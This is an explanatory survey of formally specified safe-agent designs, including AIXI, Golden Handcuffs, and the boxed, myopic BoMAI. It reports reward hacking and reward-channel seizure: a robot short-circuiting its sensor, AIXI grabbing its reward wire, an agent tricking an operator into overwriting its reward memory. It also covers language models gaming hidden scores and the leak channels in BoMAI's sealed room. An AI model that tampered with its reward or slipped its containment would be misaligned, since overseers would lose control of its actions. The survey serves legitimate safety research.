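# Formally specified safe-agent designs: which were built and tested, and why most were not

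## What a formally specified safe agent is, and what counts as testing one

A formally specified safe agent is a design for an AI system, written out mathematically, with a proof that any system matching the design avoids some kind of harm. Researchers have published such designs since the 2000s. One proof might show that an agent does not resist shutdown, and another that an agent leaves alone anything its instructions don't mention. The proofs vary widely in strength. The usual account is that hardly any of these designs run in commercial products, but this needs to be checked for each design. Following the cases requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

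### A cleaning robot on a grid

A simple example is a cleaning robot in a small flat, drawn as a grid of squares. Researchers call such a miniature world a gridworld. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of gridworlds to test for unsafe behaviour, and this example uses one of their layouts with a cleaning robot as the agent. Everything else, including the walls and furniture, is the environment. At each step the robot observes the state of the flat (what stands on which square) and picks one of four actions: left, right, up or down. It then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Reaching the dirty patch at the far end earns 50 points and ends the episode, and every step subtracts 1.

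A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent that maximises reward looks for the policy with the highest total. If one route to the dirt takes five steps and scores 45, and another takes seven and scores 43, the agent takes the five-step route. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

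When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected total, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Suppose a door on the short route is shut in half of all episodes, and going round it adds ten steps. The short route then scores 45 half of the time and 35 the other half, an average of 40, so the seven-step route becomes the better choice. If the robot cannot see the door from where it starts, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the full state of its world and has to act on probabilities that it revises as observations come in. In assistance games, one of the designs at issue, the hidden part of the state is what the user wants.

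### When the score is not the goal

In this example, a box stands in the robot's way, and both routes push it. The longer route moves the box sideways, where the robot can still push it back. The shorter route pushes it into a corner, where it stays because the robot cannot pull. The designers would rather keep the box movable, but the reward does not account for this. Leike and colleagues capture the omission with a second score, a performance function that reflects what the designers want and that the agent never observes. Here it subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the longer route scores 43 on both the reward and the performance function, while the shorter route scores 45 on the reward and 35 on the performance function. An agent that maximises reward therefore takes the shorter route, even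 though its performance score is eight points lower.

The visible reward here is a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what the designers want. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy while failing at what they wanted. A faulty sensor can also cause it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagined a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, producing the maximum reading. They then ran a small version on a grid, with one good square worth 0.9 per step and one faulty square that read 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, settled on the faulty square. After a million steps, its average observed reward was 0.92 and its average true reward below 0.01.

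Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's remark in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, separate four mechanisms, following a taxonomy that Garrabrant drew up with David Manheim. *Regressional* failure comes from an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that plays less well than its height suggests. In *extremal* failure, strong optimisation pushes the system out of the range where proxy and goal were correlated. *Causal* failure comes from acting on something that accompanies the goal without producing it, such as carrying an umbrella to make it rain. *Adversarial* failure occurs when another agent, possibly one that arose inside the system, manipulates the proxy. The robot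 in the shower does not fit neatly into any of these categories, and Demski and Garrabrant think that tampering with a reward signal could be extremal, causal or a fifth kind.

They also note that the four kinds tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with the adversarial kind last, so a weak system can pass a test that a stronger one with the same proxy would fail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the severity of the failure depends on the tail of the distribution of the proxy's errors, or roughly on how often the proxy is very wrong. Depending on the tail, optimising the proxy too far is either useless for the true goal or harmful to it.

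### Definition, assumptions, theorem

The safe designs are attempts to rule out failures of this sort by proof. Each has a definition of the agent, which specifies what it computes and how it chooses, and a set of assumptions about the world it acts in. The theorem follows from the definition and the assumptions together.

Without the assumptions, there is usually no theorem. Everitt and colleagues show this for the faulty sensor. If the observed reward may differ from the true reward in any way, then for every possible world there is another in which each true reward *r* (on a scale from 0 to 1) becomes 1 − *r* and the sensor errors change to match. The robot observes exactly the same things in both worlds, but the more true reward a policy earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because no observation tells the two apart. A policy's regret is how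 much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows which world it is in. Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

A guarantee becomes possible under three assumptions: only a limited number of squares are faulty, the robot can reach any square and stay there, and good squares are plentiful (for instance, at least half of all squares must be worth half a point or more). The agent, a simple form of the quantilizer, explores every square and then settles on one picked at random from those with high readings. If one square in a thousand is faulty, the theorem limits the agent's long-run regret to about 0.06 per step.

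The same paper also tests this agent where the theorem's assumptions do not hold. The test grid is counted as 25 squares with one of them faulty, and for those numbers the formula gives a maximum regret of 0.36 per step. But the theorem assumes that good squares are plentiful, and nearly every square on the grid was worth only 0.1. With a single good square and the cut-off for "high readings" that the theorem recommends, the agent averaged a true reward of 0.05 where 0.9 was available. With four good squares it averaged 0.77. Neither figure confirms or refutes the theorem, which does not predict how well the agent will do when its assumptions fail.

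Work throughout this literature assumes realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A programmer can arrange that for a 25-square grid. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent in the physical world cannot hold a complete and accurate model of its surroundings, because it is part of that world and smaller than it. As a result, they write, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may misidentify what causes what.

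### What counts as a test

For some designs, the lack of running code is not a flaw. Demski and Garrabrant describe an argument between a programmer, who objects that nobody could ever run a certain abstract model in practice, and a theorist, who replies that the model was only ever meant to help understand something that also matters for systems people can run. Everitt and colleagues treat the general version of their own agent, meant for worlds where standing still earns nothing, in the same way, offering its definition "for theoretical purposes only". The agent's first step is to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and a 25-square grid with five actions already has about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> of those, not counting policies that randomise.

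When someone did write code, the value of the results depends on how the code relates to the theorem. An exact implementation is running code that satisfies the design's definition, so the theorem applies to it. An approximation imitates the design without meeting all the theorem's assumptions. The random chooser on the 25-square grid is an approximation because the grid violated one of the theorem's assumptions, even though the agent followed a simple definition. A borrowed idea is a later method that uses one element of a design but does not carry its guarantee. Distinguishing an approximation from a borrowed idea takes judgement, and is often hard with language models.

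The setting matters as much as the form. Gridworlds take the fewest resources and have few features that could confuse the result. Leike and colleagues present theirs as minimal checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to behave in a warehouse. Good behaviour on the grid is much weaker evidence of good behaviour in the warehouse. Simulated games and robots come next. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal without running into unsafe areas. After that come research runs on language models, where a team tests or trains a model for an experiment rather than for customers. The most demanding setting is a production model, which a company offers to the public.

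A good score can mislead in any of them. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the gridworlds as text and tested language models on them. One world contains a shortcut that loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present, though the designers want the agent to avoid it either way. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score there and 13.4 on the hidden one. In another world, which tests whether an agent evades interruption, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached a near-perfect hidden score of 41.3. But the transcripts show that the model had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up.

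Bad scores also need careful interpretation. Çağatan and Zhao's prompts did not tell the models what the task was. When the researchers told a sister model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps of a race course, its hidden score there rose from −9 to 22, so the missing instruction had caused much of the failure. Some of the failure remained, since the Thinking model scored 48 without the instruction. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward, which widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores.

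### How laboratories shape models in 2026

Leading laboratories all train their models in stages, and none starts from a definition and a theorem. The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Anthropic describes the material for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The model is then fine-tuned on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and after that it is trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. The learned score is a proxy reward like any other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example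 of a score that comes to favour length because good answers tend to be long, after which optimisation produces longer answers that are no better. Other reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Some laboratories also write down principles for their models' conduct, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI in its Model Spec. It is not obvious even to the developers which stage contributes most to safety. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an interpretability team reported that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. The team was surprised by the finding and warned against extending it to other model families.

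The companies put evaluations, filters and monitoring around the trained model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards that operate while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and an alignment assessment that includes specification gaming and cheating. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The companies' conclusions about safety are judgements from evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding versions raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less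 certain. Such incidents would not change a theorem, though they might change confidence in its assumptions.

### The choice of cases

Seven groups of designs fit the pattern of definition, assumptions and theorem closely enough to compare: AIXI and its cautious variants, boxed and myopic agents, quantilizers, assistance games, impact measures, agents that accept shutdown, and systems built around a proof of safety. In each, someone formally defined an agent or a whole system, tied a safety claim to that definition, and meant it for AI in general rather than for one machine. Some groups fit less closely than others. Impact measures, for example, often consist of a precise penalty with a modest theorem or none. Constrained reinforcement learning for robots, the field that Safety Gym serves, is excluded because it mostly concerns limits that an engineer can list in advance, such as a collision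 or an unsafe area. The selection includes designs that people did build, at least on a small scale, and designs whose ideas may be in wide use under other names, because leaving them out would have prejudged whether such designs get built.

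## AIXI: an incomputable ideal, its working approximations and its cautious variants

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world and still collects as much reward as possible on average. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Its theorems concern learning and reward, not safety. Safety researchers use it to work out what a very capable reward maximiser would do. Some have also altered the definition so that they could prove the new agent avoids some kind of harm.

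### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about its environment. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the starting weight, which favors simpler explanations. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting, called the universal prior, in 1964.

Suppose an agent has a green button and a red one, and only two programs still fit its observations. Under a 10-bit program, green always gives 1 point. Under a 13-bit program, green gives 1 point for the first hundred presses and nothing afterwards. The weights are 8 to 1, so the agent gives the shorter program a probability of 8/9. A hundred presses of green leave that ratio unchanged, because both programs predict them correctly, and press 101 eliminates one of the two. Under the same ordinary Bayesian updating,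 programs that output probabilities lose weight more gradually, losing more when they assigned a lower probability to what happened.

Suppose also that red gives 0.9 points under both programs. If only press 101 counts, red is better, because green averages 0.89 points. With ten presses to go, the agent should try green. With probability 8/9 it collects ten points, and otherwise it gets nothing from the first press and 8.1 points from pressing red for the other nine. Trying green therefore averages 9.8 points, compared with 9 for pressing red every time. An agent that plans ahead explores whenever it expects the information to gain it more points than it loses by exploring, so it needs no separate instruction to explore.

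Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the whole rule in one line. Without the indices under the maxima and the sums that alternate with them, it is:

*a*<sub>t</sub> = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ [*r*<sub>t</sub> + … + *r*<sub>t+m</sub>] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

The last sum adds the weights of every program *q* that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards received so far, followed by one imagined future *m* steps long. The bracket contains the total reward in that future. The alternating maxima and sums are evaluated backwards from the end of the horizon. Each sum averages over what the environment might do, and each maximum selects the agent's best action at that point. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

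If a program of *K* bits can generate the true environment, the expected total of AIXI's squared prediction errors never exceeds *K* × ln 2, however long it runs. For a 1,000-bit program, that limit is about 693. This prediction guarantee assumes only that the environment is computable, which is about the broadest form of realizability.

The guarantee for action is weaker. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, but AIXI does not do best in every environment. The prior also depends on the programming language used to measure length, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a badly chosen language can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally. An agent that expects to lose too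 much reward by exploring may never find out that it was wrong. More exploration fixes this, but Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a 2021 proof that any agent guaranteed to become optimal in general environments must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

### Why nobody can run it, and what it would do

Computing the weights requires knowing which programs ever produce the observed history. Some programs run forever without producing their next symbol, and no algorithm can identify all of them (this is the halting problem). A computer can approximate the weights more closely by running more programs for longer, but it can never compute them exactly. Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which uses only programs up to length *l* and gives each one *t* units of time per decision. It is computable, but the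 number of programs doubles with every bit of length, and Veness and colleagues consider it impractical in general.

The formula also explains why several researchers expect AIXI to seize its own reward channel. It includes the reward numbers but not what the designers meant by them. Suppose a robot receives reward over a wire whenever a room is clean. One program may generate the rewards from the state of the room and another from the voltage on the wire. If nobody has touched the wire, both fit every observation so far. If the second is right, taking control of the wire yields the maximum reward at every remaining step. As with the green button, a short test may be worthwhile, and if it succeeds, the best plan is to hold the wire and keep people away from it. The argument assumes that the agent is capable enough to do this and that the test seems to sacrifice little reward. Ebtekar and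 Cohen cite versions of the argument ranging from Orseau and Ring's in 2011 to a 2022 article that Hutter co-wrote, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, built an agent based on AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. It replaced both AIXI's universal prior and its exact planner. They published versions of the work between 2009 and 2011.

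The approximation replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, a data compression method. The agent's history is stored as a string of bits. A prediction suffix tree estimates the next bit from what followed the same pattern of recent bits before. Trees differ in how many recent bits they use. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of every tree up to a chosen depth, giving simpler trees more weight. It computes this average exactly, in time that grows only with the depth. The tests used depths of 32 to 96 bits.

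The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It samples possible futures from its model, keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action, and spends more samples on the branches that look promising. The largest test, a version of Pacman, needed 26 bits to encode each step. Exact planning four steps ahead could involve up to 2<sup>104</sup> sequences, or about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>. The agent learned the game with 500 samples per decision.

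There were nine test domains. In Tiger, the agent chooses between two doors, with gold behind one (10 points) and a tiger behind the other (−100). It can pay a point to listen first, and hears correctly 85% of the time. Extended Tiger adds a chair: the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only while standing. The agent learned each domain while exploring, with 90% or more of its actions random at the start, and then played 5,000 steps without exploration. Veness and colleagues judged its play optimal or nearly so in eight domains:

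| Domain | Steps of experience | Sampled futures per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
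| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Monte Carlo AIXI ran on a machine with two four-core 2.53 GHz processors and 24 gigabytes of memory. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the agent reached the best possible average against this opponent, 1/18 or about 0.056, after five million steps. Tree search made the largest difference in Extended Tiger, where a simpler planner with the same number of samples scored −0.97. Monte Carlo AIXI equalled or beat two rival algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever they could be compared.

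Pacman was much harder because the maze measured 17 by 17 squares, the agent saw only parts of it, and the game had about 10<sup>60</sup> underlying states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

This approximation loses most of AIXI's generality. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They argue that its average reward approaches the optimum in environments that depend only on a limited stretch of recent history and always allow recovery from a mistake. They concede that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". The recovery condition also excludes irreversible harm, which a safety theorem would need to cover. None of the nine domains let the agent tamper with its reward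 signal, so the scores are evidence only of competence.

### AIXIjs and later approximations

John Aslanides wrote *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of browser demonstrations, and with Jan Leike and Hutter published a survey of the same family of agents, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017). The standard experiment is a 10-by-10 gridworld where one square dispenses 100 points three-quarters of the time and each move loses the agent a point. Each agent had 200 steps, planned six steps ahead using 600 sampled futures, and repeated the run 50 times. Aslanides scored most agents by average reward, and knowledge-seeking agents by how much of the grid they explored. He believed this was the first experimental comparison of these agents.

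He gave up context tree weighting because it learned too slowly for a demonstration, and built the hypotheses by hand. In one version the agent knows the whole maze except where the dispenser is, which leaves at most a hundred possibilities. The Bayesian half of AIXI then runs exactly, and the programmer makes sure the true maze is among the hypotheses. The method is only practical when there are few hypotheses. If the agent has to learn which squares are walls, even a 6-by-6 grid has 2<sup>36</sup> layouts, about 70 billion, which is too many for a laptop's memory. A run took around ten seconds on a desktop computer, and planning accounted for over 99% of the computation.

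*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also changes the planner. Its agent, AIQI, does not model its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action, using the universal approach to weighing hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen distance of the optimum, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. The proof also requires the agent to keep taking random actions at some fixed rate forever, which would be undesirable in a world where mistakes can be irreversible.

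Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI against Monte Carlo AIXI on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three. Monte Carlo AIXI sampled 200 futures per decision in the two games. To keep running time manageable, Kim and Lee shortened its runs and cut its samples on the grid to 40. They note that Monte Carlo AIXI can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. All three domains come from the 2010 set, but the comparison leaves out Pacman.

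### An agent that is part of its world

Faster hardware would not let AIXI model itself or another agent like it, because its hypotheses are computable programs and AIXI is not computable. It therefore cannot represent the fact that its own machinery is part of the environment and could be damaged or altered. Meulemans and colleagues propose agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and whose hypotheses can include other universal agents. Genewein and colleagues credit this framework with addressing both problems.

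According to Suwandi's *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), Cole Wyeth and Hutter showed in 2025 that a universal predictor of both an agent's own actions and the world's responses may not keep AIXI's guarantees about how the world responds to an action. Suwandi concludes that when a model is trained on whole transcripts, as language models are, predicting the transcript well does not establish that the model predicts the effects of actions well.

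A second 2025 paper by Wyeth and Hutter concerns what the agent should value. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities AIXI gives to its next observation add up to less than 1. The missing probability could represent either the agent's death or ignorance of what comes next, and the two readings lead to different value functions. A cautious designer may prefer to treat it as the probability of the worst possible outcome, which Ebtekar and Cohen mention as one way to make their agent pessimistic.

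### Pessimism and the Golden Handcuffs agent

Both cautious variants of AIXI rely on a mentor, a trusted human or program that can take control. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Hutter described an agent that evaluates its plans under pessimistic models of the world and decides by sampling when to consult the mentor. They proved that it eventually performs as well as the mentor, but not how soon. Ebtekar and Cohen regard it as the closest relative of their own Golden Handcuffs agent, which they consider simpler, with a tighter safety bound. Cohen has also worked on agents constrained to act much like a human demonstrator, whereas the Golden Handcuffs agent maximises reward almost all the time once it has run long enough.

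The agent's pessimism comes from one change to the reward scale. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number chosen by the designer. The agent always gives some weight to programs that would eventually output −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, it can gain at most one point per step by trying a new course of action, but it might lose *L*.

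At every step the agent computes the value of its best plan, which is the expected future reward, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. If this value is −1 or lower, the mentor chooses the action. Actual rewards are never negative, so the value can fall that low only if the agent assigns some probability to receiving −*L*, though that probability can be small. With *L* at 999, a 0.2% chance that −*L* begins now and lasts forever is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor.

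The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from its example. At step *t* it does so with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>, then keeps control for a stretch that lengthens slowly over time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the mentor's share of the steps shrinks towards zero, but on the schedule in their proof it shrinks slowly. If the agent discounts each further step by 1%, then around step one million it acts for roughly 100 steps between mentor stretches of about 230 steps, so the mentor is in control about 70% of the time. At step one billion the mentor's share is still about a quarter.

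Two theorems follow. The one on capability limits the agent's regret, here meaning the reward it loses compared with its best mentor. Over the first *T* steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than that mentor grows no faster than about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, so the share of such steps approaches zero as *T* grows.

The safety theorem applies to any event *E* that a program can recognise from the record of actions, observations and rewards. *K*(*E*) is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and *C* is a fixed constant. If *L* is at least 2<sup>*K*(*E*)+*C*</sup>, the agent never triggers *E* before a mentor has.

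The proof depends on a program in AIXI's mixture that runs an ordinary model of the world, checks for *E*, and outputs −*L* forever once *E* has occurred. Until then it makes the same predictions as the ordinary model, so no observation counts against it. It is longer than the ordinary model by about *K*(*E*) bits plus a fixed overhead, so it keeps a share of the agent's belief of roughly 2<sup>−*K*(*E*)</sup>, up to a constant factor. When *L* is large enough to outweigh that share, any action that would complete *E* has a value of −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only when some action has a value above −1, and it then takes the best one, so it never takes an action that would complete *E*.

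This spares the designer from listing the harms, because one choice of *L* covers every event below a certain complexity, including events nobody thought of. But the required *L* grows exponentially with the event's complexity. For an event of 100 bits it is 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, before the constant, and each bit in the constant doubles it. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. A program that recognised a serious accident in a robot's raw sensor data would be far longer, and if it took one kilobyte (8,000 bits), *L* would have more than 2,400 digits.

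A large *L* also weakens the capability theorem, whose bound contains the term 6(*L* + 1)<sup>2</sup>*T*<sup>2/3</sup>. With *L* at 2<sup>100</sup>, the bound is trivial until the agent has taken more than 10<sup>182</sup> steps. The bound is an upper limit, so a real agent might do much better. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will be needed to find out whether the balance between performance and safety can suit real tasks. They also say that the agent "is not computable", and that the 2020 paper's method for guarding only against events that a program can detect quickly would still be very slow.

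They also name other limits. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it would also avoid a success that is simple to describe but that no mentor could achieve. The mentors must be safe even in situations that the agent's earlier actions have created. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### What an approximation would have to achieve

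Suwandi analyzes a simplified setting with a finite horizon, in which a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. If the learned probabilities of future events differ from the ideal ones by at most *b*, the learned agent is sure to make the ideal handover decision only when the ideal value is further from the threshold than (*L* + 1)*b* plus any planning error. With *L* at 2<sup>100</sup>, keeping that margin below 1 requires *b* to be smaller than 10<sup>−30</sup>. Suwandi's conservative rule raises the threshold by (*L* + 1)*b* and never misses a handover. But once *b* reaches 2/(*L* + 1), the raised threshold equals the highest possible value, and the mentor stays in control permanently.

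A predictor with low average error in training can still mislead a planner, because the planner favours actions whose results the predictor overrates. In one of Suwandi's examples, the predictor is wrong about a single sequence of two-way choices. If the sequence is twenty choices long, random behaviour produces it about once in a million episodes, so the mistake hardly affects the training score. But the predictor overrates that sequence, so the planner chooses it.

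Getting every handover right is not enough either. Suwandi describes two equally likely worlds. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1 and a second action gives 0. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. The ideal agent values both actions equally and breaks the tie by choosing the first. A learned agent with a tiny error prefers the second. Neither hands over to the mentor, yet in the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned agent always fails. Suwandi adds that this does not contradict the Golden Handcuffs theorem under its own assumptions. But the example does show that an approximation would need a separate argument that the agent acts safely between handovers.

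### A model or a blueprint

The usual defence of AIXI is that an abstract model need not run to be useful, which is also the reply Demski and Garrabrant's theorist gives. Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as a notion of optimality, comparable to the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines the best choice when computation is unlimited. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine, and they doubt that AIXI's theory has been the main driver of modern AI. This is a fair defence of AIXI itself, because the argument about the reward wire depends only on the definition and would be useful even if no computer ever ran the agent.

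The argument must still be shown to apply to systems people do build. Ebtekar and Cohen cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that large neural networks favour simple explanations much as Solomonoff's prior does, and they treat AIXI as an idealised version of that tendency. Genewein and colleagues add that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited form of universal compression that improves with scale, but they say such arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. Suwandi uses the same idea as motivation and says that it does not establish the accuracy of any deployed model.

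Even if the claim is right, the Golden Handcuffs agent's safety proof requires more than a general preference for simplicity. The agent must also assign a guaranteed minimum probability to one odd kind of hypothesis, that all will go on as before until *E* happens and then the reward will be −*L* forever. Ordinary training on data in which −*L* never appears would tend to push a network's predicted probability of −*L* towards zero. Developers might have to train the pessimism in deliberately, and Ebtekar and Cohen point to a 2025 paper that did this for neural networks in a different context.

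The reply also applies less well to Golden Handcuffs than to AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen present their agent as a way to make AI safer, suggest human operators as mentors, and list computable approximations as future work, so it is reasonable to ask whether anyone can build it. Suwandi suggests starting with test worlds small enough for a computer to calculate every probability exactly. In those worlds, researchers could measure how close trained predictors come to the theory's worst cases.

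## Boxed and myopic agents: from a sealed room on paper to short-sighted training of language models

An agent gains from seizing its own reward channel only if it still counts reward at the time the plan succeeds. Making the agent short-sighted, or myopic, so that it counts only the reward it will receive soon, can remove this incentive. BoMAI and MONA are two formal designs that do this. BoMAI has not been built, but Google DeepMind has trained language models with MONA.

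### A room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) defines an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. Like AIXI, BoMAI weighs computable hypotheses about its environment, but it counts only the reward from the current episode, and its computer is in a sealed room.

The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator might ask for a research proposal, for example, and score each draft. A program could score simple tasks, but Cohen and colleagues include a person to widen the range of tasks, not as a safety measure. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.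 A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button, and the door locks again when an operator starts the next one.

The agent maximises its expected reward for the current episode and ignores reward from later episodes. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent could persuade the operator to release a program that would take over the building's computers. The program can do nothing until the operator has left, and by then all 20 rewards are fixed. The plan would earn the agent no reward and would use up steps it could have spent on the task. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "unambitious" when affecting the outside world does not help it obtain reward. An unambitious agent can still cause harm, because the operator leaves with whatever it wrote, and a persuasive but faulty proposal can do damage once somebody acts on it.

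BoMAI learns partly from a mentor, a person other than the operator. In most episodes the agent plans with the single hypothesis it currently considers most probable, but in exploratory episodes the mentor chooses every action. The chance of an exploratory episode is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain from it, both about the world and about how the mentor acts, up to a maximum of 1. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has a limited amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of an exploratory episode falls to zero.

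In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues sketch the room. They think it is "well within the budget of a nation or a large company", but nobody appears to have built it. The operator sits in a glass box and types by blocking laser beams. Around the glass are a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but dismiss the idea because a human body stops only about one every few years. The most serious leak is vibration through the supports of the glass box, and they suggest a way to damp it without working out the engineering.

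### The operator's number or the computer's memory

The argument so far can be drawn as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what can affect what. In BoMAI's diagram, no path of arrows leads from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. Cohen and colleagues point out two gaps in the argument that the agent will therefore leave the outside world alone.

The first gap is that the agent has to learn how its world works, and until it has, it may act on a false hypothesis. The second would remain even if the agent perfectly predicted everything it had ever seen. Once the operator has typed a reward, the computer stores it in memory, so the agent could hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator types or that it is whatever number the memory cell ends up holding. As with AIXI's reward wire, both hypotheses fit every observation until somebody tampers.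 But if the agent plans with the memory hypothesis, it gains by tricking the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that overwrites the cell with a 1. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that good properties of a causal diagram do not show that an agent in the situation it describes will behave well.

They fix this by penalizing memory. Each hypothesis is a program with two scratch pads, an unlimited one for use between episodes and one with *ℓ* cells for use during an episode. The program's starting weight is proportional to *β*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>, where the designer chooses *β* between 0 and 1. The operator hypothesis can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and update it between episodes, when memory isn't penalized. But to predict the reward for an action, the memory-cell hypothesis has to work out before the episode ends what the operator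 will do outside and whether the memory cell will change. That should take more scratch-pad cells. If it takes 30 more and *β* is 1/10, the memory-cell hypothesis starts with a weight 10<sup>30</sup> times smaller, other things being equal. Both hypotheses predict equally well, so later observations don't change that ratio.

### The two theorems and their assumptions

Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any margin, however small, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is no more than that margin below the mentor's in all but finitely many episodes. They describe this as human-level intelligence because it holds whatever task the operator rewards. They suspect that BoMAI would do far better than the mentor, because no person learns everything that could in principle be learned from what they see.

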